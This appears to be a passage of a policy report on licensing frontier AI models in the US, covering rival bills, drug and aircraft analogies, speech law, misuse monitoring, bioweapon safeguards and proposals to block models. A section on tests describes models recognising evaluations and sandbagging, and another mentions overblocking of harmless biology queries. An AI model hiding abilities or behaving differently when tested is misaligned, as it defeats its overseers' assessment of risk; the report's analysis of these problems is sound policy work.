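Romney and several colleagues introduced a related bill that December, but it lapsed when the Congress ended about two weeks later. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the House's main bill on frontier models in 2026, the FRONTIER Act, as relying on published plans, incident reports and review by independent organisations.

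### Two stricter designs

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would require permission much earlier. The National AI Charter framework, which Representative Pramila Jayapal released in October 2026, would license the whole company.

| | 2024 Senate framework | ControlAI's plan | National AI Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs permission | Developers of covered models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Developers above 10²⁵ FLOP, large computing providers and makers of applications | Every "AI company" |
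| Before training | Notice | Training licence | Charter for the company |
| Before release | Licence for a certain breadth of release | Application licence for stated uses | Federal approval of high-risk systems |
| Who decides | One of four possible bodies | A commission outside the Commerce Department | Congress for companies worth $1 billion or more, a new authority for the rest |

ControlAI's training licence would apply from 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the senators' threshold. Outsiders estimate that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twice that much compute. To get the licence, a developer would submit plans for managing the model's risks and for shutting it down if those risks became unacceptable. A regulator could therefore have set conditions on OpenAI's research model before the company trained it.

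The compute licence would apply to data centres and cloud providers with more than 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. One modern AI chip can reach about 10¹⁵, so about a hundred chips would require a licence. Even at full capacity, a site at that limit would need more than three years to complete 10²⁵ operations. The low limit would make it harder to hide a large training run by splitting it among small sites, but it would also cover many laboratories and companies that don't intend to build a frontier model. The senators suggested following the 2023 executive order here, but its reporting threshold for computing clusters was a thousand times higher.

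A third licence would cover applications built on a licensed model. The applicant would declare the purpose and sector, and the regulator would automatically approve applications substantially similar to ones it had already licensed. The licence is meant to stop a company from getting approval for one harmless use and then selling a general-purpose system for everything else.

ControlAI would also ban certain capabilities in AI systems of any size, including above-human intelligence in general tasks, escape from an assigned environment, and the ability to improve other AI systems. Read literally, the last ban would forbid much of the research that frontier developers now do with their own models. The senators' licence would mainly require precautions, whereas that ban would halt a line of development and should be defended as a decision to do so.

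The commission's members would serve staggered terms, with a near-even split between the parties. ControlAI modelled the commission on the Securities and Exchange Commission, but since *Trump v. Slaughter* that structure offers much less protection from the president. Fees from the regulated companies could fund the commission, as they partly fund drug regulation. But drug regulators collect fees from hundreds of companies, while an AI regulator might depend on four or five for most of its income, and each could threaten to stop developing licensed models.

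Jayapal's proposal is broader still. Her office's announcement, *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), describes combining bank charters with the federal testing required for nuclear materials. High-risk systems would have to pass safety tests in isolated government facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Each company would have a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate on its board, and would need a new charter every ten years.

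Many of the conditions have little to do with catastrophic risk. Companies could not own both AI infrastructure and AI systems, take part in search or social media, or use copyrighted works without paying. Google and Meta would have to split up to qualify. Jayapal argues that these harms all stem from the companies' market power and business models, so fixing them one at a time lets lobbyists stall each bill. She may be right about the lobbying, but if a safety licence also depends on union recognition and copyright, Congress cannot pass the biological safeguards without also agreeing on all the other conditions.

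The charter also differs from its banking model. A specialised federal office charters national banks, but Jayapal would have Congress itself approve the largest AI companies. Congress chartered the Second Bank of the United States in 1816, and its renewal became a partisan fight that ended with President Andrew Jackson's veto in 1832. A vote on Anthropic's or OpenAI's charter could easily become a similar fight.

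Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* calls revoking a charter "essentially a corporate death penalty". The threat of such a severe penalty may not be credible, because a government whose own departments rely on a company's models might never dare to close it, and the company would know this. A regulator could more credibly threaten to withdraw permission for a single model. The proposal is still a framework rather than a bill and does not define "AI company", so these problems may change during drafting.

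### Aircraft and medicines

Supporters of licensing often cite the regulation of aircraft and medicines. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, use the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a model for certification and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a model for involving a regulator throughout development. These steps correspond fairly well to the senators' framework.

| Step | Aircraft | Drugs | 2024 Senate framework |
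|---|---|---|---|
| Early development | The FAA and the manufacturer settle which safety rules apply | The company notifies the FDA, which has 30 days to block human trials | The developer gives notice before training |
| Proof | Analysis and flight tests against detailed standards | Trials in growing numbers of people, for a stated use | Evaluation of safeguards against four risks |
| Permission | A certificate for the design, then one for production | Approval for the stated use | A licence for a certain breadth of release |
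| Afterwards | Compulsory repairs or grounding | Side-effect reports, new warnings or withdrawal | No specific duties |

The FDA's handling of thalidomide is the classic case of a regulator being right to withhold approval. From 1960, Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly told the American distributor that its application lacked adequate evidence of safety, though at first she had no proof of serious harm. By the time the distributor gave up in 1962, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Kelsey had to keep declaring the application incomplete because the law then let a company start selling a drug if the FDA did not object in time. Later in 1962, Congress required companies to get the FDA's approval before selling a new drug. The senators' framework would similarly require AI developers to get approval before release.

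The analogy is weaker at the testing stage. The FDA approves a particular compound for a particular use. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, doubts that safety tests before release can work for AI models, because the risks are so broad, the models have so many uses, and the technology changes so fast. This objection applies more to the charter than to the senators' framework, whose examiners would look at only four risks. But Anthropic found even its narrower biology tests hard to interpret.

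A further difference is that patients do not try to make a drug fail. Suppose a drug causes no serious reaction in 3,000 trial patients. By a standard rule of thumb, the regulator can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3 divided by the number of patients, or 0.1 percent. Suppose examiners then send a model 3,000 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. The same calculation would be valid only if future requests resembled the test requests, but attackers look for ones that don't. Once somebody finds a method that works, thousands of people can copy it. A licence based on such a test should therefore expire or come up for review when the methods of attack change.

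ControlAI's automatic approval for "substantially similar" applications is dangerous because a small change to a model's tools or instructions can greatly change what it can do. The FAA took the same risk in 2017 when it certified Boeing's 737 MAX as a new version of a 1960s design and relied on Boeing employees for much of the checking. New flight-control software then pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor data, which contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. But a full review of every change would be impossible because AI developers update their products so often.

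Speed is a problem for first approvals too. The FDA aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months of accepting the application. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has pointed to near-weekly releases by the leading AI developers. A ten-month review might outlast a model's commercial life, and would also delay better safeguards. Mark and Scher consider slow administrative procedure one of the largest obstacles to licensing. An AI regulator would have to finish its reviews within weeks, probably by starting its tests during training.

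Koonin adds that banks cannot escape their supervisors, because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, whereas an AI developer could move abroad or publish its model. A licence could still apply to any company that sells access to Americans, wherever it is based, and few frontier developers would want to lose those customers. But such a licence would not work for published weights, which people can download from anywhere.

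### The objection that licences protect incumbents

Critics raised this objection within weeks of Altman's testimony. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that falling training costs would defeat any attempt to keep powerful models in a few hands. They also warned that licensing would concentrate the market, so that many applications would depend on the same few models and share their flaws. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, answered Anderljung and colleagues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose tool before people use it, and that reserving full access for a few companies and governments would give them dangerous power over everyone else. He proposed regulating harmful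 uses instead.

FTC chairman Ferguson made a similar complaint in September 2026, after Amodei asked for an antitrust exemption so that developers could coordinate a slowdown. He said that companies seeking both regulation and an exemption were "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was speaking personally and named no company. The Trump administration also called the exemption request "moat-digging", according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business slang, a moat is whatever keeps competitors out.

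These remarks apply only partly to licensing, because an exemption would let the companies agree on rules among themselves, while a licensing authority would set the rules and need no exemption. But a large company can afford an application more easily than a small one, and it can lend the regulator experts who will naturally describe the company's own methods as good practice. A $10 million licence would be a trivial expense for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but it would take two-thirds of the revenue of a company with $15 million.

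Supporters of licensing reply that size thresholds exempt small companies. This reply is much stronger for the senators' framework than for ControlAI's lower threshold. At illustrative prices of $2 per chip-hour and $10 million per licence, the computing for a model at the senators' 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $140 million, and the licence would add 7 percent. At ControlAI's 10²⁵ FLOP, the computing would cost about $14 million, and the same licence would add roughly 70 percent. Salaries and failed experiments would add to both totals. The reply does not apply to ControlAI's application licence, which has no size threshold, or to Jayapal's charter, which even the smallest AI company would need. Jayapal would offset this by breaking up the largest companies, so her plan would hardly favour them.

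Fixed thresholds also become outdated. As chips get cheaper, more small companies will be able to train models above the limit. The senators planned regular reviews, and a regulator could raise the limit to spare newcomers. But better training methods also let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so a higher threshold might exempt a model as dangerous as those that needed licences a few years earlier. No single threshold can protect small companies and cover every dangerous model. If the two aims conflict, a law against catastrophic risks should give priority to covering dangerous models. It would then be better to help small applicants pay for testing with public money than to exempt them.

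Altman's record makes it harder to see licensing simply as a way to keep out competitors. By May 2025, when OpenAI was far larger, he was telling senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. If licensing had plainly favoured his company, he would probably have kept supporting it. He may have thought the political climate had changed, or expected more from a light licence than from a strict one. His motives don't settle whether licensing is worthwhile, because a rule can benefit the leading companies and also protect the public.

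### The objection that licences restrain speech

American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission before someone may speak, which lawyers call prior restraints. A developer challenging a licence requirement on this ground would have to show that a model or its output is speech.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write to train models, because people read and discuss them, but not the trained weights, which are instructions to a machine. They rely partly on *Bernstein v. Department of State*, in which a researcher challenged a rule requiring an export licence to publish his encryption program. The courts that heard the case treated his source code as expression, though no Supreme Court decision settles the point. What a person writes with a model's help is probably speech too, and readers have a right to receive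 it. A licence could therefore restrict users' speech even if the weights have no protection.

The government could still win. Courts allow licensing schemes that affect speech if they have clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a judge, and if the government carries the burden of justifying a refusal. The senators' framework lacks the first three but could easily add them. Requiring the government to justify a refusal is more awkward, because the main advantage of a licence is that doubt counts against release. An official who had grounds to suspect danger but no proof, as Kelsey did at first, might have to approve the model.

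Mark and Scher note that these protections are unnecessary if a rule is "content-neutral", meaning it does not single out topics or opinions. Courts have upheld restrictions on software for what it does rather than what it expresses, including software that simulates nuclear reactions. But a condition requiring a model to refuse to explain how to make a bioweapon singles out a topic. Mark and Scher expect that such a rule might have to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest test, under which the government must show a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary.

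They think it could pass. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups even training in peaceful dispute resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. The precedent supports the importance of preventing terrorism, but it gives less support for licensing as the method. The Court stressed that the ban covered only support coordinated with the groups, and a developer that releases a model to the public isn't coordinating with terrorists.

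Critics can also argue that compulsory safety training affects lawful speech, since it can accidentally alter a model's political leanings. Mark and Scher reply that the purpose is to prevent catastrophic conduct, and that developers could reduce the side effects as they understand their models better. This reply relies largely on hope, but it supports keeping the licence conditions narrow. A licence limited to the senators' four risks would be much easier to defend in court than ControlAI's ban on systems that surpass human intelligence.

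A statute might also divide the burden of proof. The developer would have to supply specified test results, and the authority could reject as incomplete any application that lacked them, as Kelsey did. To refuse a complete application, the authority would have to give reasons and defend them before a judge. Some doubtful models would still be licensed, but a developer could no longer get a licence by choosing not to look for problems.

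## Misuse monitoring and bioweapon safeguards as licence conditions

An authority has to decide what a complete application contains before it can reject one as incomplete. A developer's assurance that it monitors misuse and has adequate safeguards against biological weapons would not be enough, since most leading developers could already give one. The conditions must be ones that a company could fail to meet. The table lists some suggested conditions, though no regulator has adopted this list.

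| Condition | What the developer submits | How the authority checks |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Share of dangerous requests caught and of harmless ones blocked | Runs its own secret set of requests |
| Coverage | Number of exchanges served and number screened | Compares both with server and billing records |
| Account checks | Rules on who gets which capabilities | Applies from test accounts and reviews a sample of decisions |
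| Human review | Number of alerts, response times and outcomes | Triggers alerts and times the response |
| Records | What it keeps, for how long, and who may read it | Asks for the history of a test account |
| Dangerous capabilities | Test results with safeguards switched off | Repeats some of the tests |
| Security of weights | Who can copy them, and results of simulated break-ins | Inspects in confidence and hires its own testers |

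The first five rows concern use monitoring, and the last column is developer oversight.

### Classifiers, reviewers and records

Monitoring usually starts with classifiers, small AI systems that screen requests and answers while a customer is using the model. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes these from abuse monitoring, in which the developer looks for suspicious patterns in an account over time, such as repeated probing for sensitive information. Both methods produce false alarms, and nearly all their alarms will be false because real attempts to build a weapon are so rare.

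Suppose customers hold 10 million conversations about biology in a week, and 10 are real attempts to get help with a bioweapon. A classifier that catches 95 percent of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones will flag nine or ten real attempts and about 100,000 harmless conversations. If a trained reviewer can read 500 a week, the developer needs 200 reviewers. A second classifier that dismisses 99 percent of the false alarms would cut that to about two reviewers, but it would probably dismiss some real attempts too. A licence that requires only "human review of flagged conversations" could therefore be very expensive or almost meaningless, depending on what the developer chooses to flag.

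Monitoring sometimes leads to action. In its *Threat intelligence report September 2026*, Anthropic describes misuse of Claude that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including biology. It shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate". Outsiders can't tell from the cases it caught how many it missed. A licence could at least replace "where appropriate" with a deadline for reporting suspected weapons work.

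Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that for some models, classifiers against bioweapons come close to 5 percent of the total cost of inference, which means running the model for users. For a company that earns $20 billion a year and spends half of it on inference, that would be $500 million, not counting reviewers' pay. This is little compared with the damage from a pandemic, but a company might be tempted to skip the classifiers if its rivals do. A licence would impose the cost on all of them. Most of the cost grows with use, so it would not fall much harder on small developers, as a flat licence fee would, although the initial cost of building a good classifier might.

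Monitoring conflicts most directly with privacy over record-keeping. A developer needs records to spot patterns over time and to help investigators after an incident, but if it keeps everything, it holds a detailed account of its customers' research, illnesses and business plans. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that monitoring every query affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not, and that the law on this is less developed than the technology.

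As a compromise for business customers, Anthropic plans to store monitoring data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without Anthropic retaining their data. Customer-controlled storage should reassure a hospital or a bank, but if the dangerous user works for the customer, investigators might depend on that customer to hand over the evidence. A licence could require developers to keep flagged exchanges for a fixed period and let them delete the rest sooner. The authority could do most of its checking through test accounts, without reading anyone's conversations.

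### The burden on biologists

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards diverted almost all biology queries to a less capable model (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Users reported that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules its classifiers follow, which it says reduced diverted biology queries by about 85 percent in its own tests (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The safeguards still restrict much of virology and toxicology.

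A clear rule for biology is hard to write because the same work can serve opposite purposes. Constantin's examples are live vaccines, whose developers must grow the pathogen they want to stop, and the blood-pressure drug captopril, which came from toxins in snake venom.

The 85 percent figure also covers only one kind of error. Anyone can check whether Fable now answers ordinary questions about lab results, but this doesn't show whether it answers more dangerous questions too. An authority should ask for the rates of both harmless questions blocked and dangerous ones answered, measured on the same version of the classifier. If it limited only the second rate, a developer could comply by blocking all biology questions. Officials would have little reason to object, because the public would blame them for an attack but would probably never hear that the blocking had delayed a vaccine by a year.

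Developers can keep safeguards from impeding some scientists' work by vetting them. Organisations can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program if its safeguards impede their research, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

Under this programme, a private company decides which scientists may use the best tools. An independent researcher or a small institute abroad may struggle to provide documentation that a large university can supply easily. A licence could require published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal, much the same protections that developers want from a licensing authority. Vetted scientists still need monitoring, because a trained scientist with bad intentions is more dangerous than a novice.

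### Eleven months without filters

A licence also needs oversight of the developer, as Anthropic's own records show. Anthropic began deploying models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, from the company's August risk report, that those classifiers did not run on traffic from its contractors until April 2026.

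The gap was probably less dangerous than a similar gap for the public would have been, since a company knows more about its contractors than about most customers. Anthropic also disclosed it. But an examiner who tested the public product in May 2025 would have found working filters and granted the licence, and a second test of that product would not have revealed the problem. Comparing the number of exchanges Anthropic's servers handled with the number its classifiers screened should have revealed it within weeks, provided the first number included contractors' exchanges.

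Ansari's study helps explain why self-regulation is weak at verifying the controls on running models. He rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying and enforcing controls on a model in use. For 15 of them, at least one large provider already runs the underlying technology. But he finds that they are ready only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low to medium capabilities. None of the 20 is adequate against a state-level operator. He also lists ways a company could cheat, such as lying about which model it is running or tampering with the mechanism meant to prove which model it is.

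Under self-regulation, the company that runs the model also runs the monitoring tools and reports the results, so verification assumes that the company is cooperating, which is what it is supposed to test. An outside authority could demand server records and punish the company for false ones, but it would still struggle against a company determined to deceive it. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement, since a second rater checked seven of the 20 and agreed exactly on five.

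### Thresholds and layers of protection

Under a licence, the authority rather than the developer would set the capability thresholds for biology and attach safeguards to each. Anthropic calls its two thresholds CB-1, for significant help with known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2, for help with new ones.

Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, screen what gets past that training, and give sensitive capabilities only to vetted users. The Frontier Model Forum notes that each safeguard has limits. For instance, filtering can remove knowledge that vaccine researchers need, and users can sometimes get around a model's training to refuse. The forum therefore recommends layering safeguards that fail independently.

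How much a second safeguard helps depends on whether its failures are related to those of the first. Suppose refusal training misses 10 percent of dangerous requests and a classifier also misses 10 percent. If the failures are unrelated, 1 percent of dangerous requests get past both, but if both miss the same requests, 10 percent do. An examiner who tests each layer separately cannot tell these cases apart, so the licence should depend on a test of the complete system as customers will use it.

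Most of these layers stop working if somebody steals the weights, and a thief can train away the model's refusals. To check weight security, an authority could inspect the developer's protections in confidence, ask which employees can copy the weights, and hire specialists to attempt a theft. It would also have to decide which thieves the developer must be able to stop. It could realistically demand defences against criminals now, but not the highest level of security on RAND's scale.

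### What outsiders can confirm about Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published with the model on 22 September, contains a finding of the kind a licensing authority would have to judge. Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, mainly because it differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had also placed below CB-2, and did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.

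Outsiders can confirm that Anthropic made this finding and test whether the public product blocks certain questions, but they cannot repeat the tests on a version without safeguards, inspect how experts graded the answers, or confirm that the disqualifying weaknesses persist when a skilled team works with the model for months.

In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic names Frontier Design and METR as outside testers, but it is unclear whether either tested for biological risks. METR used five tasks to study whether the model would speed up AI research, and states in its summary that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold. Anthropic could review and edit that summary before METR approved it. In the system card's executive summary, Anthropic cites outside testing to support its finding on AI research but mentions none for biology.

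The comparison also depends heavily on the earlier finding about Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* examines the public evidence for that finding and notes that Anthropic relies on labour-intensive tests. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May. Expert judgement may well be the best method available for such a question, but it is also the hardest for an outsider to reproduce.

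Anthropic has changed the threshold too. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to cover models that could help moderately resourced teams backed by experts. Under the new wording, which appears in a system card of 28 May, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, although the new test looks harder to meet. Twelve days later, in the card for *Claude Fable 5* and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 but could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" without its safeguards. It called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models, and the older wording would have made it harder still to place the model below the threshold.

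Applying safeguards consistently is also difficult. In July, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 lighter biology classifiers than Fable 5, although Opus 5 looked marginally better at virology than Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, asks why Fable needs stronger classifiers if Opus does not. Anthropic justified the difference by citing other weaknesses in Opus 5, such as misjudging the scope of a task. That may be right, but a licensing authority would have to state in advance how much weight it gives such weaknesses.

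A licensing body could get much of the missing evidence by asking for it. For a review of risks from automated research, Anthropic gave METR five passages it had removed from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The only obstacle to a similar arrangement for biology is the need for reviewers whom the government trusts with the details.

### A licensing decision based on 153 novices

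Researchers can test CB-1 more directly than CB-2, by putting novices in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, which ran from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models had no safety classifiers running. Participants worked without guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that represent stages in producing a virus. The virus they used is not known to cause disease.

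Only 4 of the 77 people with AI models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 percent). Nine successes are too few to settle whether the models helped. After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues decided to also pool the results of all the tasks. They estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, but the 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may instead have made success less likely. People with AI models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, which suggests some benefit. Both groups nevertheless rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

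Suppose the law requires an authority to refuse any model that makes novices more than twice as likely to succeed. The trial cannot establish whether these models break the rule, because the interval lies mostly below 2 but extends above it. The decision therefore depends on whether the developer must prove that a model is within the limit or the authority must prove that it exceeds the limit.

| Rule on proof | What the trial shows | Decision |
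|---|---|---|
| The developer must show that uplift is no more than 2 | The upper end is 2.62 | Refuse |
| The authority must show that uplift is more than 2 | The lower end is 0.74 | License |
| The authority goes by the best estimate | The estimate is 1.42 | License |

The authority could instead set a tolerable probability of being wrong. Assuming the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the published interval implies about a 13 percent chance that the true figure is above 2. The authority would license the models if it accepted a 20 percent chance, but not if it accepted only 5 percent. Laboratory results can't determine what probability is tolerable, so Congress should choose it or appoint someone to do so.

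The burden of proof also affects the quality of the evidence. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Small trials usually miss even large effects, so they benefit a developer if the authority has to prove danger. Requiring the developer to prove safety gives it a reason to pay for a larger trial. If the estimate stayed the same, a trial would need about three times as many participants, or roughly 470, to bring the upper end of the interval below 2. Even that may be too few, because part of the uncertainty comes from differences between tasks, which more participants would not reduce.

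The developer should probably bear the burden of proof when the harm would be irreversible. A tiered licence would make this less harsh. The authority could let vetted customers use the model while the developer ran the larger trial, then widen the licence if the result was good.

Even a precise result would leave much to judgement. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to complete the whole process. Real attackers would find those parts hard, so success in the trial may overstate what they could do. But people with more practice at using AI might have got more out of the same models, and the models have improved greatly since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial also provides almost no evidence about CB-2, which is about experts.

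The law would have to specify whether the limit of 2 applies with safeguards on or off. The trial tested the models without classifiers, which is the right way to decide whether a model needs safeguards. But a licence for public release should depend on how much help people can get from the model with its safeguards running. A model that far exceeded the limit without safeguards could still deserve a licence if they brought it under the limit.

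### Tests that a model can recognise

A more basic objection to licensing is that tests cannot establish safety, and a larger trial would not answer it. Tests can reveal a danger, but if they reveal none, the testers may have asked the wrong questions or failed to elicit the model's full capabilities. In Hong's trial, 40 percent of the participants with AI models never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, though heavier use did not predict success.

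The objection is stronger if the model can recognise a test. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that the model could often distinguish tests from real use. Such a model might hide a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging, and the authority would then underestimate the danger. It might also refuse more reliably during a test than it would for a customer, which would lead the authority to overestimate the safeguards.

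Anthropic had an AI model look for signs of sandbagging or refusal in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its tests of Opus 4.6's dangerous capabilities. Mowshowitz objects that this check works only if a deceptive model reveals its plan in its visible reasoning at least some of the time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

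The risk that a model deliberately underperforms is a serious objection to relying on a single test, but it affects some kinds of evidence more than others. Classifiers are separate systems, so an examiner can test them without relying on the main model's honesty. A model helping a novice through eight weeks of real laboratory work also has fewer clues that it is being tested than one answering an exam. Nobody has shown that current models deliberately fail biology tests, although this would be hard to detect if they did it well.

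Supporters of licensing have three replies. One is to require a safety case, a structured argument, with stated evidence and assumptions, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required these from offshore oil operators since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. For a model like Opus 5.5, the developer might argue that it is below CB-2, that its safeguards block most help with known weapons, that they cover all traffic, and that the weights are secure. Examiners could then challenge each claim separately. The missing filters on contractor traffic would have disproved the third claim, however well the model did in biology tests. But a safety case can also become a long document that people sign without really examining it, so this reply depends on examiners who are willing and able to challenge it.

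An authority can also build a margin into its limit. If it wants to keep uplift below 2 and believes that tests may miss 30 percent of it, it can set the limit for measured uplift at 1.4. The estimate of 1.42 from Hong's trial would then slightly exceed the limit. Engineers use similar margins for bridges, but they have long experience of how bridges fail. The 30 percent is a made-up example, and a real authority would also be guessing until it could compare many test results with what happened after release. A margin is more useful against ordinary measurement error than against a model that hides its abilities, because there is no obvious limit to how much a model could hide.

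The third reply is to keep conditions in force after release. The authority could require prompt reports of serious misuse, regular proof that the classifiers still cover all traffic, and new tests whenever the developer gives a model more powerful tools. If a danger appeared, the authority could restrict access to vetted users. These conditions can work even if the first round of tests was wrong. But they work only while the developer still controls the model, so the authority must ensure that the weights are secure before release.

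## Powers to stop a model: company plans, bills in Congress, and EU and UK rules

An authority can enforce conditions after a model's release only if it can restrict or withdraw the model when its developer breaks them. Several plans would give a government that power without requiring a licence for every model. Developers could release models without waiting for official approval, so harmless models would not be delayed. But the authority would have to notice a dangerous model and justify stopping it, perhaps when millions of people were already using it. The plans differ mainly in the grounds they require for stopping a model.

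### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* on 10 June, mainly for the US federal government. In an accompanying essay, Amodei compared AI with cars, aircraft and drugs and called for blocking or reversing the release of models that do not meet high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. The framework firmly recommends testing, public reports and penalties for false statements, but it presents the power to block a model only as a set of options for legislators.

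The rules would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is the same as ControlAI's and would by itself cover fairly small companies, but the revenue or spending requirement exempts them. The rules would therefore burden Anthropic and not its smallest rivals, though Axios expected the plan to bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. However, a newcomer with little revenue could spend $900 million a year on AI research and development and train a model as dangerous as Anthropic's without being covered. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make more sense over time.

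Covered developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. At least every six months, they would publish a risk report on all the models they offer to customers and any substantially riskier ones they use internally. The public report should let outsiders judge the risk about as they would if they had all the company's information. Anthropic already publishes similar reports under its own policy, so the plan would mostly extend that practice to its rivals.

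Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would also have to engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, test the most capable models and publish a review, including any disagreement with the company. It would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish its concerns, which is more freedom than Anthropic now gives SecureBio. Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators, and perhaps assign the best ones at random, to stop developers from picking the most lenient one.

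Under the main option for blocking models, a government agency could act if it found one of four violations:

1. The developer had not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The developer or the evaluator had found that models in use posed a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards running.

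The agency could seek a fine, bar the developer from deploying further covered models until it corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

The first three violations are the most useful part of the plan. They would let the agency hold back a developer's next model if nobody had properly examined its current ones, without having to prove that any of them was dangerous. Doubt would then count against the developer, which is the main advantage of a licence. A company could not claim to have met its obligations after a two-day audit by an auditor who was not independent.

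The fourth violation would be harder to use, because Anthropic suggests forbidding the agency to act on its own assessment of risk. If government scientists concluded that a model could help design a pathogen and the evaluator disagreed, the agency could not cite this violation. The restriction makes it harder for an administration to invent a danger to punish a company, but it also makes the evaluator's mistakes very dangerous. Ideally, Anthropic would like a government agency to be able to do the evaluator's job. That would allow action based on the government's own findings, but it would also remove much of the protection against political abuse.

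Anthropic suggested other safeguards that legislators could add. The law could require the agency to sue rather than issue orders, except for emergency measures, which would lapse if a court did not uphold them. It could also require the agency to treat equally capable models alike. S&P Global reported that the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend Claude Fable 5 two days after Anthropic published these ideas, and that the company said the action did not follow its principles for blocking unsafe models.

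### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published eight days before Anthropic's framework, would require developers to submit their most capable models to CAISI for evaluation before each major public release, once CAISI had enough staff and equipment. Under Anthropic's plan, an evaluator regularly reviews the developer's reports and models but need not see each new model before release. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would recommend safeguards but "not … approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings, explain its response and decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

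In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary named after OpenAI's plan, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) replies that an evaluator that cannot withhold permission is not really a gate. She compares the arrangement to a well-funded government red team with a disclosure requirement. She accepts that avoiding a single government censor is a legitimate aim, and that public findings and later liability may be enough for most harms. But she considers them too weak for catastrophic harms, because neither prevents a release the evaluator has warned against.

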